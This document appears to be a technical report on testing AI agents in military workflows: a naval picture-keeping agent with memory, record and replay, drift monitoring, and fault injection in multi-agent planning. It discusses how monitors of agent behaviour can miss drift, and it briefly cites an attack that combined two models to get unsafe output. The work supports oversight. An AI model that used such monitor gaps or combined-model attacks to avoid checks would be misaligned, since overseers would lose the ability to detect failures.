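It takes 2,995 independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and almost 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. Automated testing might manage 2,995 runs if testers could write that many different scenarios. Neither number is realistic for exercises with a planning staff. Civil aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a rate too low to demonstrate by flight testing alone.

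Averages can also make harmful behaviour look minor. GPT-5.5's overall safety score on τ-bench was 0.96 out of 1, which combines how often the agent broke a rule with how serious the breaches were. An AI judge found violations in about 6% of the tasks, and their average severity was between medium and high. The judge may have been wrong about some of them, and 26 tasks are too few for a precise rate. But a commander would want to see the 6% and a description of each violation, which the overall score does not show.

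Testers should therefore list unacceptable outcomes before the test and count them separately from ordinary failures. One plan that sends a convoy down a mined road should stop the test, even if the other 299 plans were excellent. They should also write scenarios meant to provoke these outcomes, for example by putting a minefield warning in a source that the workflow rarely opens. Such scenarios can show that a severe failure is possible, and sometimes why, but not how often it would happen in service.

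To prevent the worst outcomes, it's usually more practical to block the forbidden step during the run than to prove that the workflow rarely takes it. Software that rejects any route through a marked minefield is much easier to test than the language model that proposes the routes.

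## A shared maritime picture: testing when inputs and memory change

Repeated runs support a claim about reliability only while the system being tested stays the same and the testers know what went into each run. Neither condition lasts long in another scenario from Richard and colleagues, in which an agent maintains a naval task group's shared picture, the display of surrounding ships, aircraft and submarines that all the group's officers work from. The agent combines radar, aircraft, acoustic sensors and allied reports, and it chooses which of them to query based on where it judges the picture has gaps. It keeps its memory from one watch to the next, so the relieving officer inherits a current picture.

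In an invented example, radar picks up a contact at 0200 moving at 8 knots near a fishing ground, with no transponder signal. The agent stores the note "contact 14: fishing vessel". The watch changes at 0400. At 0530 the contact turns towards the group and speeds up to 22 knots. The agent could ask a helicopter to look, but because of the note it treats the contact as identified and sends the helicopter elsewhere. The new officer sees the contact labelled as a fishing vessel on the screen and can't tell that the label was a guess.

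Richard and colleagues point out that such a system passes on its inferences and observations without marking which is which. Freezing the memory would preserve the configuration the testers examined, but then the agent couldn't carry the picture across watches, which is the reason for having it. The agent also decides what counts as a gap, so a picture may look complete only because the agent has stopped searching. Testers therefore need an outside standard. In an exercise, they could compare the picture with the participating ships' position logs.

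### Four kinds of change

If the picture gets worse over a month, the cause could be any of the following, or several at once:

| What changed | Example | Where testers would find it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Fog comes down, or a contact speeds up | Position logs and weather records from outside the system |
| The sources the agent selects | It queries an allied ship instead of the helicopter | A log of every query and answer |
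| The memory | It now contains "contact 14: fishing vessel" | A dated copy of the memory from the start of each watch |
| The model or tools | The supplier replaces the model, or a radar feed switches from nautical miles to kilometres | The configuration record, if somebody declared the change |

These changes also affect each other. Fog can lead the agent to query different sources, the results go into its memory, and that memory influences what it queries on the next watch.

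### When bad weather also changes the sources

Suppose that in a trial the agent correctly identifies 94% of contacts in calm weather, when it mostly queries the helicopter, and 78% in storms, when it mostly relies on allied reports.

If the testers assigned the weather at random, as they could in a simulator, the drop of 16 points is a sound estimate of how much storms harm the whole system. A commander may not need to know more. An engineer who wants to fix the problem also needs to know whether the storm made the contacts harder to identify or the agent chose worse sources. To find out, the testers have to impose the sources themselves:

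| Weather | Source the testers impose | Possible result A | Possible result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Helicopter | 94% | 94% |
| Storm | Helicopter | 88% | 70% |
| Storm | Allied reports | 78% | 78% |

In result A, the storm lowers the score by 6 points and the switch to allied reports lowers it by another 10. In result B, the storm lowers the score by 24 points and the switch raises it by 8. The total drop is 16 points in both, so A and B would look identical without the storm runs that use the helicopter. If an engineer stopped the agent from switching, it would do better in A and worse in B.

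Testers can't get the missing figure by searching the log for storm runs in which the agent used the helicopter, because it may have sent the helicopter only to nearby contacts, which are easier to identify. Richard and colleagues similarly warn that logs can show which sources went with which results but don't prove that the sources caused them.

Sometimes the comparison is impossible at sea because the storm grounds the helicopter. The agent then has no real choice, and any simulated footage from the helicopter's camera would be a guess. It would be more useful to test whether allied reports are good enough in storms.

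### From recorded inputs to live ones

A practical way to separate the four kinds of change is to start with everything fixed and release one thing at a time:

1. **Fixed recorded inputs.** Testers run the agent perhaps 20 times on the same recorded night, with the same model, tools and starting memory. Any differences between the results are run-to-run variation.
2. **Controlled changes.** Testers change one thing, for example by adding fog to the recording, imposing a source, planting a note in memory or replacing the model. They compare the effect with the variation they have already measured. They then try some combinations, because an outdated note may do harm only in fog.
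3. **Live inputs with full logging.** The agent runs alongside the ordinary watch team, who don't see its output at first. For every input, the log records the source, the time the information was acquired, the query that produced it and the notes the agent had read by then.

If the agent does worse on live inputs than the controlled tests suggested, the log helps testers guess why. They can then use that night's recording to test the guess under controlled conditions. Inputs that an enemy has planted in the agent's sources need separate tests.

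### Record and replay

To run the same night again, testers need a recording that can supply the responses to the agent's queries. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that saves the input and output wherever an agent calls its model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. In a full replay, the software returns the saved output at each of these points. The run is then identical each time, but it never calls the model, so it tests only the ordinary code between those points. In a cut-point replay, testers run some points live and take the rest from the recording. For the maritime agent, they could run the model live and use the radar's recorded output.

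Chawla and Koul tried the method on six incidents, including a trading agent that mistook a sum of money for a number of shares. The cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code in all six. But each incident had only three steps, a simulated model and no loops, so the result is weak evidence that replay would work for a whole night at sea.

Replay fails when the agent makes a new query. If the recording holds answers to two helicopter queries and the agent makes a third, Chronicle stops with an error, which is better than inventing an answer. But it matches answers to queries by their position in the sequence, so if the agent made the same two queries in reverse order, each would get the other's answer. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that the released version doesn't detect changes of order that leave the counts the same.

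*The Replay Gap* (2026) measured how quickly agents diverge from the recording when researchers replace the model early in a run. In 74% to 77% of cases, the first action after the switch differed from the recorded one. Repeats without a switch also differed at that point, in 35% of cases on one setup and 6% on the other. A tester who kept following the recording after an early switch would have judged 92% to 97% of the later decisions against a situation that never occurred.

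Recording more than the agent asked for helps with some sensors. A radar sweeps in all directions anyway, so if a ship saves everything its radar detects, testers can use the recording to answer new radar queries about that night. But no recording can show what the helicopter would have seen if it had flown north instead of south, and the contact might have changed course on seeing the helicopter. For queries like this, testers need a simulator, or they have to stop the run and count it as unresolved. They should also report how many runs included queries the recording couldn't answer. In the other runs, the agent behaved as it did before, so reporting only those would hide most of the change in its behavior.

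### Empty, neutral and misleading memories

The simplest memory test is to rerun a recorded night with an empty memory. If the agent now queries the helicopter about contact 14, something in the memory had stopped it before. But any extra text can distract a language model, so a good test also includes another run in which the memory holds only harmless notes of the same length as the original.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, used this design to test whether a user's personal preferences affect unrelated work. In one of their 105 civilian scenarios, the memory includes a note that the user skims novels. The agent must merge a large product catalogue and should choose "comprehensive" validation, not "quick". The researchers ran each scenario five times with an empty memory, five times with neutral notes and five times with biased ones. They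 counted how many important settings moved from their empty-memory value towards a worse one.

With neutral notes, 5% to 12% of the settings got worse, depending on the model. With biased notes, 38% to 83% did, and the effect appeared in all eight models. ("Tool-drift" here means this difference between memories, not a change over time.)

These are worst-case figures because an AI model revised each scenario over several attempts to make the effect as large as possible. They don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Each scenario also involved only one tool. Part of the effect came from words that appeared in both the notes and the settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped notes between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

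The defences only partly worked. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its rate from 50% to 33%, still above the 7% for neutral notes. A separate filter removed every biased note from the benchmark, but in 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant notes. Such a filter could discard the report that a frigate's radar had failed.

A naval test team could reuse the design with its own scenarios. It might plant a note that the commander likes short briefings, then check whether the agent queries fewer sources. The settings to watch are those that trade care for speed, such as how many sources must agree before the agent labels a contact.

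### Planting outdated facts

A note that was true when the agent wrote it can become false without anyone contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 everyday scenarios. In one, a user says they cycle to work and, months later, mentions that they have broken a leg. The researchers placed both remarks in long conversation histories and asked about each change in three ways. The table gives an invented naval version of each question and the results of the best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

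| Type of question | Naval version | Correct when the new remark concerns the same fact | Correct when it affects the old fact indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | "Does the frigate's radar still cover the north?" | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that it still holds | "Since the frigate covers the north, where should the helicopter go?" | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new fact without mentioning it | "Plan tonight's helicopter flights." | 71% | 55% |

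If the frigate reported that its radar had failed, that would be new information about the same fact, while a report that it had gone into port would bear on the radar coverage only indirectly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 55.2% of the time overall, and the next-best model 31.3%. Models released since then may well do better, and nobody has run the benchmark on naval reports. The large differences between the rows matter more for test design than the overall scores. A tester who asked only the direct question could conclude that the model handles outdated facts well, but a busy officer is more likely to ask a question that contains the old assumption.

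Checking that the agent found the new information isn't enough either. When Chao and colleagues tested one memory system with questions that contained the old assumption, it retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases but still answered wrongly in 99% of those.

They also built a prototype that decides which older notes are still valid whenever new information arrives. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, the prototype raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But on questions that depended on the new fact without mentioning it, it answered only 32% to 43% correctly. A request to plan tonight's flights also depends on the new fact without mentioning it, so a navy would have to test the planning itself.

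### Following a correction through summaries and copies

Suppose the helicopter identifies contact 14 as a warship at 0700, and the officer corrects the note. By then the wrong label may also be in the handover summary, a subagent's notes, the patrol plan and a report to an allied ship.

Summaries cause particular trouble because they tend to drop doubts. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), 62.5% of model-written summaries presented an open question as settled. A "possible fishing vessel" at 0200 can become a "fishing vessel" by 0400. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Always-On Agents* that an old summary can also override fresh evidence if the agent's search ranks the summary higher.

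*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes that the system record which earlier items each stored item was derived from. When somebody corrects a note, software follows these links, withdraws everything derived from the note, builds new versions and restores them once they pass a check. This depends on the system creating the links when the agent writes each item, which Richard and colleagues found deployed systems rarely do.

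A repair can also look successful and fail later. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) tested a method that repairs only the memory items it can trace to a fault, using 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support. The method immediately restored more correct answers than a broader repair by an AI judge, and at lower cost. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the broader repair.

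For the maritime agent, testers could plant a wrong label for contact 14, let the agent pass it through one handover, and then correct it. After ten minutes, after an hour and on the next watch, they would check every place where the wrong label might survive. They would also repeat the next watch several times from the repaired memory to see whether the mistake comes back. Timing matters because officers may act on the old label until every copy has been corrected. The task group can't withdraw a report that an ally has already received, but testers can check that the agent sent a correction.

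Checking stored records before the agent acts on them may prevent some of this damage. In *StateWise* (2026), an ordinary agent with corrupted records in memory was correct 38.7% of the time, while one that diagnosed and repaired the records first was correct 93.3% of the time. The experiments involved software repositories, where a tool can often look up the true state. That may be harder at sea, for example when a ship is 40 miles away with its transponder switched off.

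### Measuring drift in service

Once the agent is in service, testers can monitor whether its behaviour changes. Suppose that during testing 50% of its tool calls went to radar, 30% to allied reports and 20% to acoustic sensors, but last night the shares were 30%, 30% and 40%.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of shares are. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. The calculation starts with the average of the two sets, here 40%, 30% and 30%. For each set, it multiplies every share by the base-2 logarithm of that share divided by the average share, and adds the results:

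- Testing: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.044
- Last night: 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.4) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.042

The divergence is the mean of the two, about 0.043 bits.

This number is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the agent made only 20 tool calls last night, chance alone would produce a divergence at least this large on roughly one night in ten. If it made 200, chance would almost never do so. These estimates assume that the calls are independent, but they aren't, because one strange noise can prompt a dozen acoustic queries. A better method is to calculate the divergence for each of, say, 40 ordinary watches. If it stayed below 0.015 on nearly all of them, somebody should look into last night, but if it exceeded 0.04 on a dozen of them, last night was ordinary. Storms and calm weather need separate baselines, and so do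 a new memory and one that has been filling up for six weeks.

The choice of baseline can determine whether an agent falls below or above the alarm limit. In a simulation, *Recursive Governance* (2026) found that three agents were at 70% to 83% of the limit with one baseline and more than 120% with another.

Reusing an alarm limit from another system is risky for the same reason. *Qualixar OS* (2026), which describes software for running groups of agents, applies the Jensen-Shannon divergence to the scores that AI judges give. The software suspends a judge when the divergence exceeds 0.877, a limit that comes from 18,000 sessions of a different framework. That limit would be useless for the maritime agent's tool calls, because the divergence would be only 0.61 bits even if the agent stopped using radar and allied reports and relied only on acoustic sensors.

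### When a changed priority is correct

The shift towards acoustic sensors would be right if the commander had warned of a submarine at midnight, but wrong if the agent had misread an order about surface ships. The shares could be the same in both cases. Richard and colleagues found no established criterion for telling useful adaptation from drift in an agent's goals.

The log therefore has to include orders and intelligence reports as well as tool calls. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), an authorised change of goal sets a new reference, and testers should measure later drift from there. The paper also gives a short proof that no monitor can always certify from the record alone that a run did not drift. The proof depends mostly on the assumption that two runs can leave the same record even though only one of them drifted. That assumption is realistic on a ship, where a commander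 may change the priorities by voice.

Testers can check that the agent adapts correctly by replaying one recorded night several times with the submarine warning and several times without it. The agent should query the acoustic sensors more often only when it has received the warning. If it ignores the warning, the share of its calls going to each tool stays the same, so the drift monitor shows almost no change even though the agent has failed.

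### What to retest when the model changes

Suppose the supplier replaces the model after four months in service. The testers would ideally run the same recordings with the old and new models, each with the memory from the original test and with the current memory. If only the new model with the current memory does badly, it may be misreading notes that the old model wrote. A navy that rents its model may lose access to the old one, so it should save a large set of the old model's results beforehand.

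Much of the earlier work remains useful as test material, but most of the results no longer apply:

| Earlier evidence | Does it survive a new model? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of access controls and logging | Mostly, if that software hasn't changed | Run a quick check |
| Recorded nights, position logs and scoring rules | Yes, as test material | Reuse them, and add some new nights |
| Run-to-run variation and tool-call shares | No | Measure them again before setting alarm limits |
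| Memory and correction tests | No | Rerun them with empty, neutral and current memories |
| Results from live watches | No | Run the new version alongside the watch team first |
| Trials with officers | Partly, for example on whether they can read the display | Repeat those on catching errors, because the new model may make different ones |

Testing on recorded nights is the quickest way to start. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes running a new model on saved tool outputs and comparing its observations and conclusions with the old model's, step by step, across a batch of perhaps 50 cases. Agreement doesn't prove the new model is correct, since both models may wrongly call contact 14 a fishing vessel. Testing on live watches in several kinds of weather would probably take longer than the US department's 30-day target allows.

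A new tool can require almost as much retesting as a new model. If the task group adds a drone as another source, the agent may stop querying the helicopter even where the drone can't help. The testers should repeat some of the old scenarios with the drone available but useless. If only the units of a radar feed change, the testers may only need to check the conversion and rerun the scenarios that use that radar.

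### When approval expires

Approval for the maritime agent could lapse on the same conditions as the airfield claim, which ended after 90 days or after any change to the model, tools or feeds. Two more conditions would cover changes that nobody declares:

- The memory has grown beyond the largest size in the tests.
- The drift measure has exceeded its limit on three watches in a row, and no order or report explains why.

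The task group also needs a fallback for when the approval lapses. It might display the raw sensor reports without the agent's labels until the retest is complete.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a gradual loss of confidence instead of a fixed date. It multiplies an agent's test score by e^(−λt), where t is the time since the last test and λ sets the speed of decay. Under this formula the score falls quickly at first and more slowly later, although the paper describes the reverse. If the score halves in 90 days, it loses 21% of its original value in the first 30 days and only 13% in the last 30. Time is also a poor measure of change, because a ship's agent may add nothing to its memory during three months in port and hundreds of notes during one busy week at sea.

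Regular tests on fresh material deal with this better. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes drawing a new sample of recent events at set intervals and withdrawing the certificate if the results exceed a limit. The maritime testers could take five recent watches every month, work out what was there, and compare that with the agent's picture.

### A frozen copy for comparison

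Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen reference copy of the agent, with the model, configuration and starting memory that the testers approved. Testers would periodically give the same live inputs to the frozen copy and to the agent in service. If both use the same model and tools, any difference beyond run-to-run variation probably comes from what the agent in service has accumulated in memory.

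Many of those differences will be improvements. For example, the agent in service has the failure of the frigate's radar in its memory, which the frozen copy lacks. Somebody therefore has to judge the differences rather than just count them. The frozen copy may also query sources that the agent in service never used, and the testers will have no recorded answers to give it. The comparison also won't reveal faults that both copies share, such as confusing two similar ship types.

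### Change plans from medical devices

Retesting everything after each small change would be slow, a problem that medical device regulators have also faced. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers submit a change plan with the original application for a device that uses AI. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and validated, and their likely effects. The agency published a further version of the guidance in August 2025.

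A navy could use the same three parts. For example, it could approve in advance a second radar of a type the testers have already examined, provided that the agent passes 100 recorded scenarios with both radars connected. The plan would also describe how the extra radar might affect the agent's choice of sources. The navy could approve memory growth up to the tested size in the same way. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, although it exempts purely military systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that adaptation the provider planned for in its original assessment isn't a "substantial modification". But without records that allow a replay, the provider can't distinguish normal variation from a real shift in behaviour.

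Only some kinds of change suit such a plan, even for medical devices. A manufacturer retraining its own image classifier can describe the new data and the expected effect, but a navy renting a commercial model usually can't do this for the next version. The plan could still set the tests that any new model must pass, which would save time, but the navy would need to review the results before approving the model. The plan shouldn't cover giving the agent a new power, such as sending the helicopter without asking an officer.

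## Operational planning by several agents: faults that appear only in combination

Operational planning may involve several agents, whereas the maritime picture depended on one. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, an orchestrator receives a campaign objective and assigns the supply plan to one subagent, the strike plan to another and the intelligence collection plan to a third. It combines their plans into options for the commander and revises the options as the enemy moves or the weather changes.

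Every subagent can do its own job properly and the combined plan can still fail. In an invented example, eight aircraft have to refuel at a forward airfield and then destroy a bridge:

| Subagent | Its plan | The test it passes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | A convoy delivers fuel to the airfield at hour 12 | The fuel arrives before the deadline in the order, with an escort all the way |
| Strike | The aircraft refuel at hour 6 and strike at hour 7 | The aircraft have the range, and the enemy is using the bridge at that hour |
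| Collection | A drone watches the bridge from hour 5 to hour 8 | The drone covers the strike and photographs the damage |

The supply subagent reports that the airfield will have enough fuel for the operation. This is true from hour 12, but the strike subagent sends the aircraft to refuel at hour 6, when the tanks are empty. Moving the strike to hour 13 would solve the fuel problem, but the drone leaves at hour 8, so nobody would see whether the bridge fell.

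A human staff might well have noticed the fault, because the logistics officer and the strike planner would have had to talk to each other. Richard and colleagues point out that these exchanges also served as checks, which disappear when an orchestrator takes over the coordination.

### Why passing the parts does not pass the whole

The planning agents exchange free text, so testers have no list of permitted values to try. With conventional planning programs, a message might have a field for the delivery hour, and a tester could try every permitted value.

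Better wording alone wouldn't make the plans compatible. Suppose the supply subagent can pass its test by delivering fuel at hour 4, 8 or 12, and the strike subagent can pass by refuelling at hour 6, 10 or 14. In three of the nine possible pairs of plans, the fuel arrives too late. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal any of these three faults, however many tests were run.

Richard and colleagues call this joint inconsistency. They also describe errors that seem more authoritative each time an agent relays them, and behaviour that nobody can trace to a single component. They cite an experiment in which a malicious user got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment didn't involve an orchestrator or a military task, but it shows that testing two models separately can be a poor guide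 to how safe they are together.

### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

The best-known evidence on such failures is civilian. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 1,642 traces (records of runs) from seven multi-agent systems working on coding, maths and general tasks. The researchers developed a list of 14 failure modes by studying 150 traces closely with human experts. A language model then labelled most of the collection without human review.

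They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.88 among the human experts and 0.77 between the model and the humans. The examples in the last column below are invented.

| Group and share of failures | Failure modes | Example from the bridge plan |
|---|---|---|
| System design, 44.2% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | The supply subagent starts choosing targets |
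| Misalignment between agents, 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against its own reasoning | The strike subagent doesn't ask when the fuel will arrive |
| Checking the result, 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking wrongly | The orchestrator never compares the two hours |

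A test team can use the 14 modes as a checklist, but the percentages are less useful. They depend on which systems the researchers chose, and the models date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3. The percentages also seem to have changed between revisions of the study. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) cites a figure of 36.94% from the study for coordination between agents and calls that the largest group.

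Newer models still have trouble with checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to agents that investigate faults and found that wrong checking separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode on the list. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it occurred in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones, so runs often succeeded despite a wrong check.

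The list also assumes that the agents share a workspace. In a coalition, each country's agent might keep its own memory. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that some of the 14 modes, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise in that case, but other failures do, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful capability.

### The framework matters, and so does chance

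The framework that passes messages between agents, calls tools and handles errors can affect results about as much as the model. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested three mid-priced models in each of three frameworks, keeping the tasks, tools and arrangement of agents the same. Over six sets of tasks, the average gap between best and worst was 14.2 percentage points for models and 12.4 for frameworks. On one set of travel tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 in one framework and 59.5 in another.

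The smolagents framework forces a tool call at every step, which led GPT-5-mini to keep asking the user for clarification. When it reached the limit of five questions, it misread the error message and repeated the same call up to 23 times. This fault didn't occur with GPT-5-mini in the other frameworks or with the other models in smolagents, so testing the model and the framework separately would have missed it.

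Emde and colleagues compared only models of similar price and speed, and a much stronger model would probably make more difference than a framework. Chance also inflates both averages, because the best of three noisy scores will beat the worst even when there is no real difference between them. If chance gave each score a standard deviation of 5 points, that alone would produce an average gap of about 8.5 points.

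Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured how large chance differences can be. They gave Haiku 4.5 the same 100 customer-service tasks under three setups, two of which shared information about failed attempts. On the first attempt there was nothing to share, so one of the sharing setups was effectively identical to the setup without sharing. These two differed by 10 percentage points in the first round and did not differ in the second. Over both rounds the difference was 5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12. Another pair differed by 18 points in the first round, which looked statistically significant, but in the second round the difference was 3 points in the opposite direction.

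Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then looked at ten published gains from coordinating agents, and seven were below 12 points. Richard and colleagues treat this as evidence that the effect a test must detect is smaller than the system's own variation. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy are rightly more cautious and call the comparison illustrative. The ten gains come from different models, tasks and measures, any of them may be real, and the chance differences disappeared in a small trial with airline tasks.

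A planning team would therefore have to measure the variation in its own system. On the retail tasks, detecting a real improvement of 10 points would take about 249 tasks, with both versions attempting each one. Detecting an improvement of 5 points would take about 1,003 tasks.

### How errors grow or fade

A wrong fuel figure may disappear at the next subagent or spread through the whole plan. Experiments have given conflicting results on which arrangements of agents spread errors most.

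*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors built up 1.77 times as much in a chain as in a star, where a central agent connects the others, and 1.69 times as much as in a mesh, where agents connect directly to each other. Averaging explains the difference, because the average of four agents' independent estimates has half the typical error of one estimate (1/√4). If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the improvement falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.3, and if all four agents rely on the same wrong report, averaging gives no improvement.

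*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also favours a central agent. It cites a study in which errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator managed them, and it attributes the difference to the fact that a coordinator can check each result. The comparison is shaky. By the paper's own formula, the factor can't exceed the number of agents, so 17.2 would require at least 18 agents unless the cited study measured something else.

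*From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread quickly through a hub or a densely connected group and more slowly in a decentralised one. In its model, an error grows when the rate at which agents adopt it, multiplied by a measure of how connected they are, exceeds the rate at which they correct it. For the decentralised group, the fitted adoption rate was about 15 times the correction rate, so decentralisation probably only delayed the spread of errors.

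These results may be compatible. A hub that checks what it receives can stop a subagent's error, but an error that starts in the hub or gets past its checks can reach every agent. For the bridge plan, testers would learn more from seeing how the orchestrator handles a wrong fuel figure than from looking at how the agents are connected.

Discussion between agents doesn't always help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced confident forecasts because later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case, mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In a third, the agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates. Planning agents that did this might agree to refuel at hour 9, which is still three hours too early.

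The path that messages take can also vary. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a team of coding agents with unchanged settings exchanged 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in another. Results differed little between sessions when the task fixed the order of work, as a chain does. A chain may therefore be easier to test than other arrangements, though it may also accumulate more error.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to use component tests to predict how an error will affect the whole system. They ran each question-answering task twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. From these measurements they estimated how each agent responds to errors, then combined the estimates along the path of messages to predict the effect on the final answer. They tested six arrangements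 of agents, including a chain, a debate and a hierarchy. On average, the predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a model that left out the individual agents.

So testers can learn something about the whole workflow from tests of individual agents if they measure how each agent responds to bad input inside the workflow, not just whether it gives good answers to good input. However, Yu and colleagues used open models and factual questions, and they predicted how much the answer changes, not how likely it is to be wrong.

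### Planting an error at each handover

Engineers have long tested other systems with fault injection, which means planting a known error and watching what happens to it. Richard and colleagues suggest doing this at the handovers between agents. Testers can alter a correct message so that it shows one of the 14 failure modes, or replay a bad message from an earlier failure.

For the bridge plan, testers could proceed as follows:

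1. They record a clean run in which the fuel arrives at hour 12 and the aircraft refuel at hour 13.
2. At one handover, they change the fuel's arrival from hour 12 to hour 2. The convoy schedule in the database still shows hour 12, so an agent that looked would find the contradiction.
3. They let the rest of the run continue live, and repeat it 100 times.
4. They record whether an agent caught the error, passed it on unchanged, or enlarged it by altering another part of the plan, for example by moving the strike to hour 3.
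5. They do the same at every other handover, and also run the workflow without an error to count false alarms.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Handover with the planted error | Caught | Passed on | Enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply report to the orchestrator | 62 | 20 | 18 |
| Orchestrator's brief to the strike subagent | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Orchestrator's brief to the collection subagent | 18 | 74 | 8 |
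| Strike plan back to the orchestrator | 70 | 22 | 8 |

The strike subagent bases its work on its brief without verifying it, so this handover most urgently needs a check. The difference between 62 and 70 could easily be due to chance.

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones, because a model's own mistakes tend to fit the rest of its text. Some errors are impossible to catch. For example, if the database also showed hour 2, no agent could find a contradiction. Testers should count such cases separately.

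No message in the original bridge plan was false, so planting false messages would not have revealed the conflict. Testers also need to swap in plans that are each valid but don't fit together, such as a delivery at hour 12 and refuelling at hour 6, and see whether any agent compares the hours.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

Suppose the orchestrator checks the fuel figures and a separate validator agent checks them again, and each catches 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% get past, and the second check has achieved nothing. With a correlation φ between the misses, the share that gets past both is:

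0.04 + 0.16φ

At φ = 0.5, 12% of errors get through. Out of 500 errors, that is 60, compared with 20 if the checks were independent and 100 if they overlapped completely.

Fault injection can measure how many errors two checks both miss. If testers plant 100 errors and each check misses 20, both should miss about four of the same errors if the checks fail independently. If both miss the same 15, the second check caught only 5 of the 20 errors that the first one missed, or 25% instead of the expected 80%.

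Agents built on the same model are likely to have the same faults, because they may misread a phrase in the same way. Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two models can fail together for the same reason, and recommend buying from more than one supplier. A second supplier adds a contract and another product to retest at every update, and doesn't help when both models read the same inaccurate report.

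A weaker second check can be the better choice if it is of a different kind from the first. A check that catches only 60% of errors, but independently of the first, leaves 8% undetected (0.2 × 0.4), compared with 12% for an 80% check with φ = 0.5. For the bridge plan, a few lines of ordinary code that compare the delivery hour with the refuelling hour would be more independent than another language model, and much cheaper to run.

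### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Would it prevent the fuel conflict? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structured handover messages | Yes, if the hour is a required field and software compares the two plans | Someone has to design the fields, and a useful warning may not fit any of them |
| Independent validators | Probably, if a validator sees both plans | Delay and false alarms |
| Undo points | No, but they could limit the damage | Every agent's actions need recording, and some can't be reversed |
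| One agent for all three plans | Perhaps, because both hours are in one place | No parallel work, and no handovers for testers to inspect |
| Retesting when a member changes | Only if the tests include such a conflict | A new round of tests for each change |

*Maat* (2026) describes software that checks handovers between agents with fixed rules. It can reject a message with a missing field, detect that a name has changed between handovers, or stop an agent from acting outside its role. These checks are easy to test because they give the same result every time, but they can miss an error such as the wrong hour entered in the correct field. Cemri and colleagues similarly doubt that standard message formats are enough, since agents misunderstood each other even within a single framework.

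Validators vary a lot in what they check. In one system that Cemri and colleagues examined, the validator confirmed that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. A validator for the bridge plan could fail in the same way if it checked only that each plan had all its sections. False alarms also matter, because a validator that wrongly rejects 5% of good messages will stop a run with five handovers at least once about 23% of the time.

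Richard and colleagues describe a proposed design in which validators inspect each agent's output while the system saves its state and records how to reverse each action. If the conflict is found at hour 3, the orchestrator could return to the last consistent plan. If the aircraft have already taken off, the orchestrator could only propose a new order, such as diverting them to another airfield. The design hasn't been tried in command and control.

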